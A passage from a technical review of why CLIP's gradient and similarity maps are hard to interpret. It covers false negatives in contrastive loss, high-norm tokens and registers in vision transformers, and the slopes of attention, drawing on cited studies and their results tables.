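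The random vectors also do little about false negatives. A random vector with hundreds of dimensions is nearly at right angles to any sentence embedding. At a temperature of 0.05, all 192 together add a few hundred to the denominator, while one sentence with a similarity of 0.8 adds almost nine million. The loss therefore pushes that sentence away about as hard as before. With three times as many random vectors as sentences, the method still improved the average score of a standard language model, BERT-base, from 76.25 to 77.63. Part of this gain may be luck in the choice of ratio, since the score was 77.11 with twice as many random vectors as sentences and 76.81 with four times as many.

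### Removing false negatives from image-only training

*Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) comes much closer to testing the claim made by Gong and colleagues, who don't cite it. It studies networks that learn from images without captions or labels, and measures how far their accuracy falls when an attacker makes the small change to the pixels that does the most harm. One comparison used existing networks trained on ImageNet and let the attacker change each pixel value by at most a quarter of a grey level.

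| Architecture | Training method | Uses negative pairs | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Category labels | No | 76.7% | 16.2% | 79% |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | Yes | 69.0% | 4.4% | 94% |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | No | 75.3% | 10.8% | 86% |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | No | 74.6% | 17.3% | 77% |
| ViT-B/16 | Category labels | No | 81.1% | 47.0% | 42% |
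| ViT-B/16 | MoCo v3 | Yes | 76.7% | 27.9% | 64% |
| ViT-B/16 | DINO | No | 78.0% | 51.5% | 34% |

The two contrastive methods, SimCLR and MoCo v3, have the largest drops for their architecture. BYOL and DINO also learn without labels, but they use no negative pairs and are slightly less fragile than the networks trained with labels. SwAV has no contrastive loss either, but it forces images to spread evenly over clusters and is more fragile than BYOL. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that the even spread of embeddings causes the fragility. False negatives would then be one cause of the spread among others.

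They also varied the false negatives directly. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR classified 92.7% of images correctly, but only 13.7% when an attacker could change each pixel value by one grey level. A contrastive network that used category labels to avoid false negatives reached 24.3% under the same attack. The researchers then trained SimCLR again but treated very similar images as suspected false negatives, lowering the similarity threshold from 0.99 to 0.7 during training. Accuracy under attack rose to 19.3%, which closes about half the gap with the network that used labels.

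This is good evidence that false negatives make a classifier easier to fool, at least in image-only training. (The paper is inconsistent about the method. Its formula counts suspected false negatives as matches, while the text says the method avoids pulling them together.) But accuracy under attack depends on two things. If $m(x)$ is the distance from an image's embedding to the nearest point where the classification would change, then an attack within the radius $r$ can succeed only if

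$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{m(x)}{L_r(x)}$$

An embedding can be easy to attack because it is steep, with a large $L_r(x)$, or because the image lies close to a boundary, with a small $m(x)$. Gupta and colleagues argue for the second explanation. In the SimCLR network, the average distance between images from different categories was only 1.19 times the distance within a category, compared with 1.98 times in the network that used labels. They infer that false negatives spread each category out and leave many images near its edge. They assume that deep classifiers are typically smooth, so their results may show a loss of semantic smoothness with no change in how steep the embedding is. They didn't measure gradients or saliency maps, so their experiment doesn't show whether removing false negatives would have made the maps cleaner.

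### The rival account: common images near the mean

In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2025) propose that CLIP adapts to false negatives by making its responses to common images less sharp. They studied the embeddings of a ViT-B/32 before they were scaled to length one, using the 5,000 images of the COCO validation set and their captions.

Image and caption embeddings form two separate clouds in this space. Two of the 512 dimensions are enough to tell an image from a caption without error. Each cloud is a thin shell with almost nothing near its centre. Once the mean image embedding is subtracted, the lengths of the image embeddings average 7.59, with a variance of only 0.19. The shells are ellipsoids, stretched more in some directions than in others. Their means are far from the origin, at 0.94 times the typical shell radius for images and 1.03 times for captions.

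The offset gives the network a way to express uncertainty. If the shell were centred on the origin, a typical vector would be nearly at right angles to most of the others, and no vector would be moderately similar to all the rest. With an offset, a vector pointing towards the mean is fairly similar to all the others. Levi and Gilboa illustrate this with 1,000 random vectors of 512 dimensions, centred first on the origin and then on the point (10, 5, 5, 0, 0, ...). In the second case, the cosine similarity between the mean and a typical vector works out to about 0.48, compared with only about 0.23 between two typical vectors.

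Suppose that ten captions in a batch fit a photograph of a plate of food equally well. The loss counts only one of them as correct, and the network can't determine which one from the photograph and captions. Scoring a wrong caption much higher than the rest makes the loss large, so the average loss is lower when all ten get similar scores. Levi and Gilboa call this semantic blur and predict that common themes, which have more false negatives, will lie closer to the mean.

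To test the prediction, they define the conformity of an embedding as its average cosine similarity to all the others in the set. If $\hat{v}_j$ is embedding $j$ scaled to length one, then

$$C(v_j) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k \neq j} \hat{v}_j^\top \hat{v}_k \;\approx\; \hat{v}_j^\top \Big( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \hat{v}_k \Big)$$

On COCO, conformity has a correlation of 0.9998 with the cosine similarity to the mean, for both images and captions. Levi and Gilboa present this as excellent agreement with their hypothesis, but it follows from the formula. The right-hand side is a constant times the similarity to the mean of the scaled vectors. That mean points in almost the same direction as the mean of the original vectors when the original vectors have similar lengths. The constant also follows from the geometry. An offset of 0.94 times the radius implies that the similarity to the mean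 should be 1.46 times the conformity, and the fitted factor for images is 1.461. A model trained without any false negatives would show the same correlation if its embeddings formed a shell like this.

The correlation therefore can't show whether common themes lie near the mean, because conformity measures how similar an embedding is to the others, not how often its theme occurred in training. The examples are more persuasive. "A picture of some food on a plate" has high conformity and "A vintage yellow refrigerator surrounded by wood cabinetry" has low, but the first caption is also vaguer. An independent test could use the human judgements in *ECCV Caption* to check whether captions that fit more images lie closer to the mean.

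Levi and Gilboa also tested whether the offset helps the loss. They treated the validation set as one batch and moved every image embedding by a multiple of the image mean $m_{\text{img}}$, while leaving the captions in place:

$$v_j' = v_j - \alpha\, m_{\text{img}}, \qquad -1 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the image embeddings are in their original positions, and at $\alpha = 1$ they are centred on the origin. Moving the embeddings towards the origin lowered the loss for pairs that CLIP matched correctly and raised it for pairs that it mismatched. The total loss was lowest close to $\alpha = 0$.

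This fits their account, but training had already adjusted the whole network to minimise the same loss, so a shift in any direction should increase it, whatever the reason for the offset. The mismatched pairs also include real mistakes, not only false negatives. A more informative test would remove the known false negatives from the batch and check whether the best position moves towards the origin.

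If Levi and Gilboa are right, false negatives mainly reduce the contrast between common images, and there is no obvious reason for this to make gradient maps noisier. It could even lower the gradients for such images. But semantic blur is also about distances between whole images, and Levi and Gilboa didn't examine how the embedding responds to changes in pixels. Their account is a reason to doubt that false negatives cause rough gradients, but it doesn't rule this out.

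### What Gong and colleagues measured

Two tables in the appendix of Gong and colleagues' paper are relevant to smoothness. For the first, they added faint random noise to images and used SSIM to measure how similar the Grad-CAM maps looked before and after. Identical maps score 100%. They left out simple-gradient maps because the original CLIP's were already too noisy. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise in grey levels.

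| Noise level | Original CLIP | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.18% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 82.98% | 99.96% |
| 5 | 77.56% | 99.79% |
| 7 | 73.62% | 99.37% |
| 9 | 70.58% | 98.55% |

People can't see noise of one grey level, but it noticeably changes the original CLIP's maps. This is the best evidence in the paper that CLIP lacks input smoothness, since it shows that gradients taken at a late layer depend on tiny pixel details. It doesn't show why they do, because the table includes no ordinary classifier and no CLIP model trained with fewer false negatives. The 91% figure could be typical of vision transformers.

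The improvement after fine-tuning provides little evidence about the cause either, since the fine-tuning trains for stability under small changes. SSIM may also overstate the improvement. Fine-tuning makes the maps sparser, and two almost entirely dark maps score high in the dark areas even if their bright spots differ.

The second table concerns semantic smoothness. Gong and colleagues sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 66 broader categories, excluding an "other" category. They trained a linear classifier on top of each encoder and computed the entropy of its predictions, first over all classes and then over only those in the same category as the correct class. Entropy is low when one class gets most of the probability and high when the probability is spread over many classes. Following earlier work, they reason that an interpretable model captures which classes are related, so a picture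 of one breed of dog should also get some probability for other breeds.

| Model | Entropy over all classes | Entropy within the category |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on category labels | 1.32 | 0.15 |
| Original CLIP | 5.75 | 2.06 |
| CLIP after adversarial fine-tuning | 5.44 | 2.09 |

They point to the rise from 2.06 to 2.09 and conclude that the smoothness imposed by fine-tuning can improve semantic smoothness. But by the same measure, the original CLIP scores far higher than the network trained on labels, which had no false negatives of CLIP's kind. If false negatives had badly damaged CLIP's semantic smoothness, its score should have been low. The gain from fine-tuning is tiny compared with the gap between those two networks.

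The measure itself is also doubtful, because entropy rises with a classifier's general uncertainty. If the logarithms are natural, the highest possible entropy over 1,000 classes is 6.91, and CLIP's 5.75 is equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over 314 classes. (If they are base two, it is equivalent to 54.) A classifier this uncertain will also spread probability within the right category. Separating recognition of related classes from general uncertainty would require adjusting the classifiers to the same entropy over all classes before comparing them within categories. The table doesn't show that CLIP is semantically smooth, but it gives no support to the claim that false negatives have made it non-smooth.

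### Whether CLIP misplaces similar images

In a separate debate, researchers disagree about whether distances between CLIP's image embeddings mean anything. The loss compares images only with captions, never with each other. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leaves the distances between images poorly calibrated, a problem it calls intra-modal misalignment. Two images can be equally far from the caption "a photo of a cat" whether they are close together or far apart, and a photo of a cat may end up closer to a photo of a dog than to another photo of a cat.

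They tested this on image retrieval, the task of finding pictures that show the same thing as a given one. They replaced the given picture's embedding with a text embedding, which they made by freezing the network and adjusting an invented word until the embedding of "a photo of" followed by that word was as close as possible to the picture's. Searching with this text embedding found more of the right pictures than searching with the image embedding. Over more than fifteen datasets, including some for text retrieval, comparing image embeddings with text embeddings worked better than comparing embeddings of the same kind. The problem was smaller in SLIP, a variant of CLIP whose loss also compares images with each other.

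Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, dispute both the theory and the evidence. Their theoretical reply is that CLIP compares each image with a great many captions, which together fix its position. If $X_I$ and $X_T$ are matrices whose rows are image and text embeddings, with as many texts as the space has dimensions, the table of similarities is $S = X_T X_I^\top$, and therefore

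$$X_I^\top = X_T^{-1} S$$

The similarities between images, $X_I X_I^\top$, then follow from the similarities between images and texts, provided that the text embeddings span the whole space. (Herzog and Wang write that the text embeddings only need to be distinct, which is not quite right.) Under this condition, the argument shows that image distances aren't arbitrary, but not that they are good. False negatives lower the similarity between a dog photograph and captions that fit it, and any such error would carry over to the distances between images.

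Their experiments are more relevant to semantic smoothness. On a simple set of cat and dog photographs, CLIP's retrieval score was 87.1 when it searched with an image and 99.3 when it searched with text. DINOv2 and DINOv3, strong encoders that learn from images alone, scored even lower on image-to-image retrieval, at 81.8 and 84.3. This is evidence against earlier work that took such a gap as a sign of misalignment. With 16 labelled examples of each animal, CLIP classified 99.7% of the pictures correctly, so its embeddings clearly separate cats from dogs.

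Herzog and Wang attribute the low retrieval scores to ambiguity in the task. A picture of a cat on a sofa resembles other cats, but also other sofas, and the encoder can't determine from the picture alone which the user wants. To test this, they projected the embeddings onto the directions along which sentences of the form "a photo of" plus an ImageNet class name vary most. The average retrieval score of a ViT-B/32 CLIP over 13 datasets rose from 41.6 to 49.0, while the invented-word method reached only 42.9. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 improved by similar amounts, 5.6 and 5.8 points, although SigLIP 2 also trains on comparisons between images. When the task was to find driving scenes with the same weather, the projection lowered the score by 2.3 points, because it had removed information about the background.

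Two photographs of dogs can therefore lie far apart because the encoder also represents the beach, the light and the style of the picture. This would lower $M$ even if false negatives did no harm, and $M$ would change if the categories were kinds of weather instead of kinds of animals. Low similarity between images of one category is thus weak evidence that training has pushed them apart by mistake.

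The results are less reassuring for the original CLIP than for its successors. When Herzog and Wang classified images by comparing them with a few labelled examples, SigLIP beat DINOv2 with two or more examples per class, but CLIP did worse than DINOv2 at every number of examples. With 16 examples and the better of two classifiers, the averages over 11 datasets were 85.3% for SigLIP, 83.3% for DINOv2 and 79.5% for CLIP. These models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss. Herzog and Wang say that their experiments don't strictly disprove misalignment, and they didn't vary the number of false negatives.

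### An experiment that would settle the link

Nobody seems to have compared CLIP's Lipschitz constants or gradient norms with those of other image encoders, or varied the false negatives in CLIP's training and measured the effect on its gradients. *Compressive Visual Representations* (2021) did estimate local Lipschitz constants for image-only contrastive encoders, by comparing photographs with slightly altered copies, such as brighter ones. Encoders trained to retain less surplus information about each image had lower estimates for all eight kinds of alteration. The same procedure would work on CLIP's image encoder.

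To test directly whether false negatives make the embedding non-smooth, researchers could train three copies of one vision transformer on the same image-caption pairs, with the same batch size. They would need to know which captions fit which images, either from human judgements or from captions written to a known scheme. They would train the first copy with the ordinary loss. For the second, they would drop the false negatives from the loss's denominator. For the third, they would instead drop an equal number of true negatives that are just as similar to the image, such as captions about a wolf on the beach. Without the third copy, they couldn't rule out that any improvement in the second came from an easier task. They would fix the temperature near 0.01, because false negatives have little influence at higher values.

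The measurements would have to cover both kinds of smoothness. $L_r$ and $B_r$ would show whether the embedding and its gradient maps had become more stable, and $M$ would show whether similar images had moved closer together. The pointing game could test whether the maps located the object more accurately. If Gong and colleagues are right, the copy without false negatives should have clearly lower values of $L_r$ and $B_r$ than the other two copies. If only $M$ improves, false negatives affect how images are arranged but not the noise in the maps. Repeating the runs with a ResNet would show whether the effect depends on the architecture.

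An easier test could use the existing CLIP model, with no new training. If false negatives make gradients unstable, noise should change the maps more for images that fit many captions than for unusual images. *ECCV Caption* already provides counts of matching captions for more than a thousand photographs. The result would only be suggestive, because common and unusual scenes also tend to differ in how cluttered they are.

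## What in the vision transformer makes explanation hard

The other cause Gong and colleagues name is "the inherent nature of ViT", but they don't say which part of the architecture they mean. Several parts could make an explanation unreliable, and they affect different kinds of map. A similarity map compares each patch token with the text, so it would be ruined if the tokens no longer described their own patches. That would not make a pixel gradient noisy, because the gradient follows the whole computation from pixels to output and doesn't depend on any patch token describing its own patch.

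### Patch tokens that lose track of their patch

Attention mixes information between patches in every layer, so a patch token can lose information about its own patch. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) tested this by training a linear classifier to predict a patch token's position in the image from its final vector. For OpenCLIP-B, an open reproduction of CLIP, the classifier picked the right position out of 196 for only 6.8% of ordinary patch tokens. Its average error was 3.9 patches, compared with 5.35 for always guessing the centre. In the same test on DINOv2-S, a smaller ViT trained only on images, the classifier picked the right position out of 1,369 in 28% of cases, with an average error of 1.1 patches.

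Both networks are ViTs, so the architecture allows tokens to lose information about their position but doesn't make this inevitable. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute DINOv2's better result to the part of its loss that trains the network to predict the content of hidden patches. They didn't train a version without that part, so other differences between the models could matter too.

CLIP's loss ignores the final patch tokens, so its derivative with respect to them is exactly zero. The patch tokens one layer earlier do receive a training signal, but only through the last round of attention, in which the class token attends to them. This trains them to be useful to the class token, which doesn't require them to describe their own patches. Because Grad-CAM relies on gradients, it would return an empty map if applied to the final patch tokens, so it has to use an earlier point in the network.

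A token could describe a dog's ear well without recording where the ear is, though. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, tested the tokens' content more directly. Using a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet's category labels, they scored each patch by the cosine similarity between its token and the class token, then blanked out patches in the input image. Removing more than half of the patches, starting with the highest scores, did not reduce accuracy. Starting with the lowest scores instead reduced it by up to 60% when 70% of the patches were gone. The patches whose tokens most resembled the class token mattered least to the network's accuracy, so a map that used this similarity to measure importance would rank the patches almost backwards.

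Shi and colleagues suspect that the network spreads information about the object into the many background tokens, and that global attention makes this possible. To test this, they trained versions of a small ViT in which some layers allowed attention only within small windows, and counted how often the highest-scoring patch fell inside a box drawn around the object.

| Layers with windowed attention | ImageNet accuracy | Highest score inside the box |
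|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 50.1% |
| Four | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| All | 63.9% | 59.8% |

This is the best evidence that attention over the whole image contributes to the problem, because the architecture changes while the training method stays the same. The effect is moderate. A patch picked at random would also land in the box fairly often, since the object fills much of most ImageNet photographs. The network with windows everywhere is also much less accurate, so the networks at the two ends of the table differ in more than the location of their information.

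In another experiment, they enlarged the patches of a ViT-Base from 16 to 28 pixels. The share of hits rose from 44% to 52%, and accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. They attribute the rise in hits to a drop of about 10% in the proportion of background tokens. But larger patches also cut the number of tokens in a 224-pixel image from 196 to 64, which could affect the result in other ways.

### High-norm tokens in the background

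A few patch tokens also make attention maps harder to interpret. These maps show how strongly the class token attends to each patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reports that in large ViTs they often have bright spots on empty sky or bare walls. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.4% had a norm above 150, and these high-norm tokens produced the bright spots.

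A few patches that take most of the attention can spoil a whole attention map, because the weights add up to one. If four of 196 patches take 90% of the attention, each gets 22.5% on average, and each of the others gets about 0.05%. A picture scaled to its brightest point would then show four dots on black, even if the small weights traced the object perfectly.

Darcet and colleagues found that these high-norm tokens appear where a patch closely resembles its neighbours and so adds little information. They trained linear classifiers on single tokens. On a dataset of aircraft types, the classifier identified the right type 17% of the time from an ordinary patch token and 79% from a high-norm token, close to the 87% from the class token. A patch's position and pixels were much harder to recover from high-norm tokens than from ordinary ones. The researchers concluded that the network reuses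 tokens from uninformative patches to store facts about the whole image.

They gave the network somewhere else to store them by adding learned input tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and are discarded at the end. Models trained with registers had no high-norm patch tokens. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but most of their experiments used four.

Registers helped CLIP only slightly. They removed the high-norm tokens from an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and preserved its zero-shot accuracy, which was 60.1% with registers and 59.9% without. But an algorithm that finds objects using the network's internal vectors did slightly worse with registers, locating 37.1% of objects on one dataset instead of 38.8%. For DINOv2, the figure rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. The algorithm used OpenCLIP's value vectors, which carry the content that attention passes on, and these looked free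 of outliers even without registers. The keys and queries, which set the attention weights, appeared to have outliers. High-norm tokens in CLIP therefore mostly harm explanations built on attention weights.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) traces the high-norm tokens to a small set of neurons. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the tokens appear just after the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are strongly active at all the affected positions. Moving these neurons' activity to another position moves the high-norm token there. Moving it to an empty extra token outside the image makes that token work like a register, without retraining.

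This left zero-shot accuracy at 71.3%, whereas switching the neurons off lowered it by about 20%. The network evidently depends on the stored information, but that information doesn't have to be stored in a patch. Adding the extra token raised the overlap between the attention map and the outlined object (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) from 34.7% to 40.0%, but lowered the share of correctly labelled pixels from 76.0% to 74.2%. High-norm tokens therefore explain part of the mismatch between CLIP's attention maps and the objects, but most of the mismatch remains without them.

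Jiang and colleagues also showed that when a patch's token becomes an outlier, the patch's own content is largely lost to the network. In a set of about 1,000 photographs, a misleading word written over an object made CLIP choose the written word in 50.5% of cases. Moving the high-norm tokens onto the writing cut this to 7.5%, about the same as covering the writing in the image. A bright spot on an outlier patch therefore doesn't mean that the network relied on what the patch shows.

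Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated several of the original tests on more models. They treated the 2% of tokens with the highest norms as outliers in every model, including DINOv2-S, which has no real outliers and serves as a comparison.

| Model | Token | Position correct | Average position error | Error in recovering pixels | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | Ordinary | 45.5% | 0.7 | 337 | 50.0% |
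| DINOv2-G | Outlier | 7.6% | 7.4 | 926 | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | Ordinary | 6.8% | 3.9 | 573 | 59.2% |
| OpenCLIP-B | Outlier | 8.2% | 6.4 | 984 | 69.5% |
| DINOv2-S | Ordinary | 28.1% | 1.1 | 383 | 55.6% |
| DINOv2-S | Outlier | 19.2% | 1.3 | 522 | 57.0% |

In OpenCLIP-B, outliers hold more information about the whole image and less about their own pixels, as in the largest DINOv2. The result for position is less clear, because outliers give their exact position slightly more often than ordinary tokens but have a larger average error, which is even worse than guessing the centre. Ordinary tokens in OpenCLIP already hold very little information about their position, so outliers cannot hold much less.

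The replication also weakens the idea that the ViT architecture by itself produces high-norm tokens. The original DINO has none, and OpenCLIP-B has at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, so neither architecture nor size alone explains them. Bright spots in an attention map don't always fall on high-norm tokens, since some in DINOv2-L fall on tokens with ordinary norms.

A newer study of what these tokens do is harder to apply to CLIP. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) broke token vectors down into simpler features and concluded that high-norm tokens mainly hold background texture. Deleting the five most active features of these tokens changed the network's final patch tokens by only 0.3%, compared with 48% for registers. But they used the small DINOv2 and picked the top 2.37% of tokens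 by norm, a share taken from the giant model. If the small model has no outliers, as the replication found, they were probably studying ordinary tokens. Deleting the five least active register features also did about as much damage as deleting the five most active, so the 48% is weak evidence of what any one feature means.

High-norm tokens don't account for CLIP's other bad maps. When Shi and colleagues scored patches by their similarity to the class token, the highest score fell inside the object's box in 39.8% of images for an OpenCLIP ViT and 37.6% for one with registers, so removing the outliers did not help. Gong and colleagues' fine-tuning makes gradient maps much cleaner, but they note that it does not fully remove high-norm tokens from the background, so gradient noise and high-norm tokens are evidently at least partly separate problems.

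### Steep slopes and uneven gradients

Noisy gradient maps need an explanation in terms of slopes, and attention does have an awkward property here. Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, meaning that no single number limits how steeply its output can change over all possible inputs. A small case shows why. Take three tokens that are single numbers, $x$, $a$ and $-a$, and let each serve as its own query, key and value. The output for the first token is

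$$f(x) = \frac{x\,e^{x^2} + a\,e^{ax} - a\,e^{-ax}}{e^{x^2} + e^{ax} + e^{-ax}}, \qquad f'(0) = \frac{1 + 2a^2}{3}$$

The slope at zero is 1 when $a = 1$, 67 when $a = 10$ and 6,667 when $a = 100$. Larger tokens make the attention weights switch more abruptly from one token to another and make the output change more at each switch.

This matters less for CLIP because a ViT normalises each token before attention, which stops $a$ from growing without limit. The normalisation can be steep when a token's entries are almost equal, but implementations add a small constant that keeps the slope finite. Pixel values are also limited. CLIP's ViT therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant over real images, but we can't infer from the lack of a global one whether it is large.

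A ResNet has a global bound, but it can be too loose to be useful. If each of 50 layers could double the difference between two inputs, the bound would be about $10^{15}$. CLIP's ResNets also use attention in their final pooling step, so they don't avoid the problem entirely. In the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, the ViT trained on category labels was more robust to attack than the ResNet-50. That test doesn't isolate steepness, and the training recipes differed, but the result doesn't suggest that ViTs are always less smooth.

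Smoothness does seem to matter for explanations. *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis (Fel, 2024), reports a link between 1-Lipschitz networks, which never enlarge the difference between two inputs, and explanations that agree better with human reasoning. This supports the idea that rough functions give poor explanation maps, but it doesn't show that attention causes the roughness.

Attention also distributes gradients unevenly. Suppose that one token, with query $q$, reads from normalised tokens $z_j$ whose keys are $k_j = W_K z_j$ and whose values are $v_j = W_V z_j$. One attention head returns the weighted average $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$, with weights $a_j$ proportional to $e^{q^\top k_j/\sqrt{d}}$, where $d$ is the length of a key. If $g$ is the gradient of the final similarity with respect to $o$, the gradient that reaches token $j$ by this route is

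$$a_j\left(W_V^\top g + \frac{g^\top (v_j - o)}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_K^\top q\right)$$

The attention weight $a_j$ multiplies every term, so in the example with four dominant patches, the outliers would receive several hundred times as much gradient as other patches if the expressions in brackets were equal. The second term is the credit for attracting attention. It approaches zero as $a_j$ approaches one, because $o$ then approaches $v_j$. A head with nearly all its attention on the dog's face therefore passes back almost no gradient for whatever drew the attention there.

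Layer normalisation adds another distortion. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, which also divides the gradient passing back through it by $\sigma$. A token ten times as long as its neighbours gets a tenth of the gradient from this step, which partly offsets the extra attention it attracts. Multiplying a centred token by a constant doesn't change the normalised result, so the slope in that direction is zero. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input to divide the output among its parts therefore give a token a total of zero at this step. Batch normalisation in a trained ResNet instead applies the same fixed scaling to every image.

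These operations make the gradient a poor measure of how much a patch contributed, even though it is still correct as a slope. Attribution methods such as AttnLRP and LibraGrad therefore change how they propagate relevance backward through them. If better rules gave clear maps for an unchanged CLIP, some of the noise would come from the attribution method rather than the encoder.

These effects vary from token to token, so they could make a map patchy, but they don't directly explain speckle within a patch. The speckle is probably due partly to the ViT's first step. In a ViT-B/16, each patch contains 768 numbers, and a single matrix $E$ turns them into a token. If $h_j$ is the gradient at that token, the gradient over the patch's pixels is $E^\top h_j$, a weighted sum of fixed patterns stored in $E$. This sum need not follow the outline of an object or match the next patch along their shared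 edge. Averaging the map over each patch would remove the speckle, but the result would be useful only if the token gradients were useful.

### The paper cited for the "inherent nature" of ViTs

Gong and colleagues cite one paper for their claim about ViTs, and it is about image classifiers in general. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with human judgements of which parts of a picture matter. The judgements came mainly from ClickMe, a game in which players revealed the parts of an image they thought would help a neural network partner recognise the object. For every network and image, they made a simple gradient map and calculated its rank correlation with the human map for that image. They divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between two halves of the group of players, so 100%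 would mean a network agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

DenseNet121, a convolutional network from before the rise of ViTs, agreed most with people, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, also convolutional, was the most accurate network in the study, with 85.8% on ImageNet, but its agreement was only 22%. The ViT for which the paper gives an exact score reached 28.7%, between the two convolutional networks.

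The paper therefore supports a claim about accurate networks, and gives no reason to single out ViTs. It lists only ten networks as ViTs, and the references for that group include MLP-Mixer, which has no attention. The link with accuracy also has exceptions, such as BagNet33, a convolutional network with just 63% accuracy that also scored 22%. Low scores were common across the networks tested. The average of all the human maps, which is brightest near the centre, predicted individual human maps better than about half the networks did.

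Fel and colleagues also found the trade-off after shrinking the maps by a factor of 16, which leaves about one value per patch for a ViT with 16-pixel patches. Most pixel speckle would average out at that scale, so it can't be the whole reason for the poor agreement.

Their main experiment is evidence against an inherent limit of the architecture. They added a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the network's gradient map and the human one. With no change to its architecture, the ViT's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4%. This shows that a ViT can have gradient maps that people recognise as sensible, but not that ordinary training could produce them, because they trained directly for the agreement they measured.

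Before this extra training, the same ViT's attention maps matched the human maps more closely than its gradient maps did, but afterwards the gradient maps were closer. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, had a correlation with the human maps of 0.393 before the extra training and 0.38 after it. The gradient maps changed greatly while the attention maps did not, so how interpretable a network seems can depend on which map is used.

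This paper has two more limits as evidence for the claim about CLIP. It studied image classifiers, and Fel and colleagues say that their work doesn't show how much their training method would help a model like CLIP. Agreement with people also tests an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model.

### Comparing CLIP's own ResNets and ViTs

There is little evidence on CLIP itself. Gong and colleagues remark that simple gradient maps get harder to read from ResNet-50 to ViT-B to ViT-L, but they base this on eight examples per encoder, without any scores. The photographs and prompts also differ between encoders ("bear" and "infant" for the ResNet, "cutting board" and "broccoli" for the ViT-L), so harder scenes could explain some of the difference.

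Even if the trend is real, it isn't mainly an effect of the ViT architecture. Going from ResNet-50 to ViT-B changes both the architecture and the size, while going from ViT-B to ViT-L keeps the architecture and makes the network about three and a half times as large. If the maps get worse at that second step too, then size, depth or accuracy must play a part, as the results on human agreement would suggest.

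Shi and colleagues do give numbers, but for a different kind of map. They compared ResNets and ViTs under three kinds of training, again counting how often the patch most similar to the whole-image vector lay inside the object's box.

| Training | ResNet | ViT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 25.7 |
| DINO (images alone) | 71.1% | 45.3% | 25.8 |
| CLIP (OpenCLIP) | 53.9% | 39.8% | 14.1 |

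The ViT does worse in every row, which looks like a clear effect of architecture. CLIP training also goes with a lower score for the ResNet, 14.5 points below the one trained on labels, so the architecture can't be responsible for everything. (CLIP's ResNets can have inverted maps too.)

But the comparison is biased in favour of the ResNets. For a ViT, the vector for the whole image is the class token, which is separate from the patches. For a ResNet, Shi and colleagues use the average of the patch vectors, so every patch is part of the vector it is compared with, and patches with longer vectors count for more. If the object produces the strongest responses, its patches contribute most to the average and will tend to resemble it. In CLIP's ResNets, the image embedding comes from the attention pooling step, not from this average. A fairer test would use the average patch vector for both architectures,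 and the true embedding for both as a second measure.

None of these figures measures gradient noise, which Gong and colleagues set out to explain. The original CLIP release would allow a better comparison without new training, because it includes ResNets that use about 4, 16 and 64 times as much computation as the ResNet-50. Researchers could give all eight encoders the same photographs and prompts, and plot the pointing-game score of the simple gradient against size and accuracy. If the large ResNets had maps as noisy as those of ViTs with similar accuracy, "the inherent nature of ViT" would explain little of the noise.

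## Why similarity maps highlight the background, and how they have been repaired

CLIP's similarity maps tend to score the background higher than the object, such as a lawn higher than the dog on it. Gradient noise can't be the cause, because a similarity map uses no gradients. Small changes to the encoder's last layer can make the dog score higher than the lawn without any retraining, but researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions from these fixes about what causes the problem.

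### From patch tokens to a map

A similarity map uses the final patch tokens, which CLIP itself discards. Each one goes through the same final normalisation and the same projection matrix $P$ as the class token. The score of patch $j$ is the cosine similarity between the result and the text embedding $v$:

$$M_j = \frac{(P z_j)^\top v}{\|P z_j\|}$$

where $z_j$ is the normalised patch token. For a ViT-B/16, the 196 scores form a 14 by 14 grid. The last steps enlarge this grid to the size of the photograph and stretch the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

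$$\tilde{M}_j = \frac{M_j - \min_k M_k}{\max_k M_k - \min_k M_k}$$

A CLIP ResNet gives a 7 by 7 grid in the same way, using the outputs of its attention pooling layer at 49 positions instead of patch tokens.

Stretching the scores to fill the colour range hides how well the text fits the image. Scores from 0.20 to 0.21 get the same range of colours as scores from 0.05 to 0.35, so the map only shows how well each patch matches the text relative to other patches in the same image.

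### Objects that score below their surroundings

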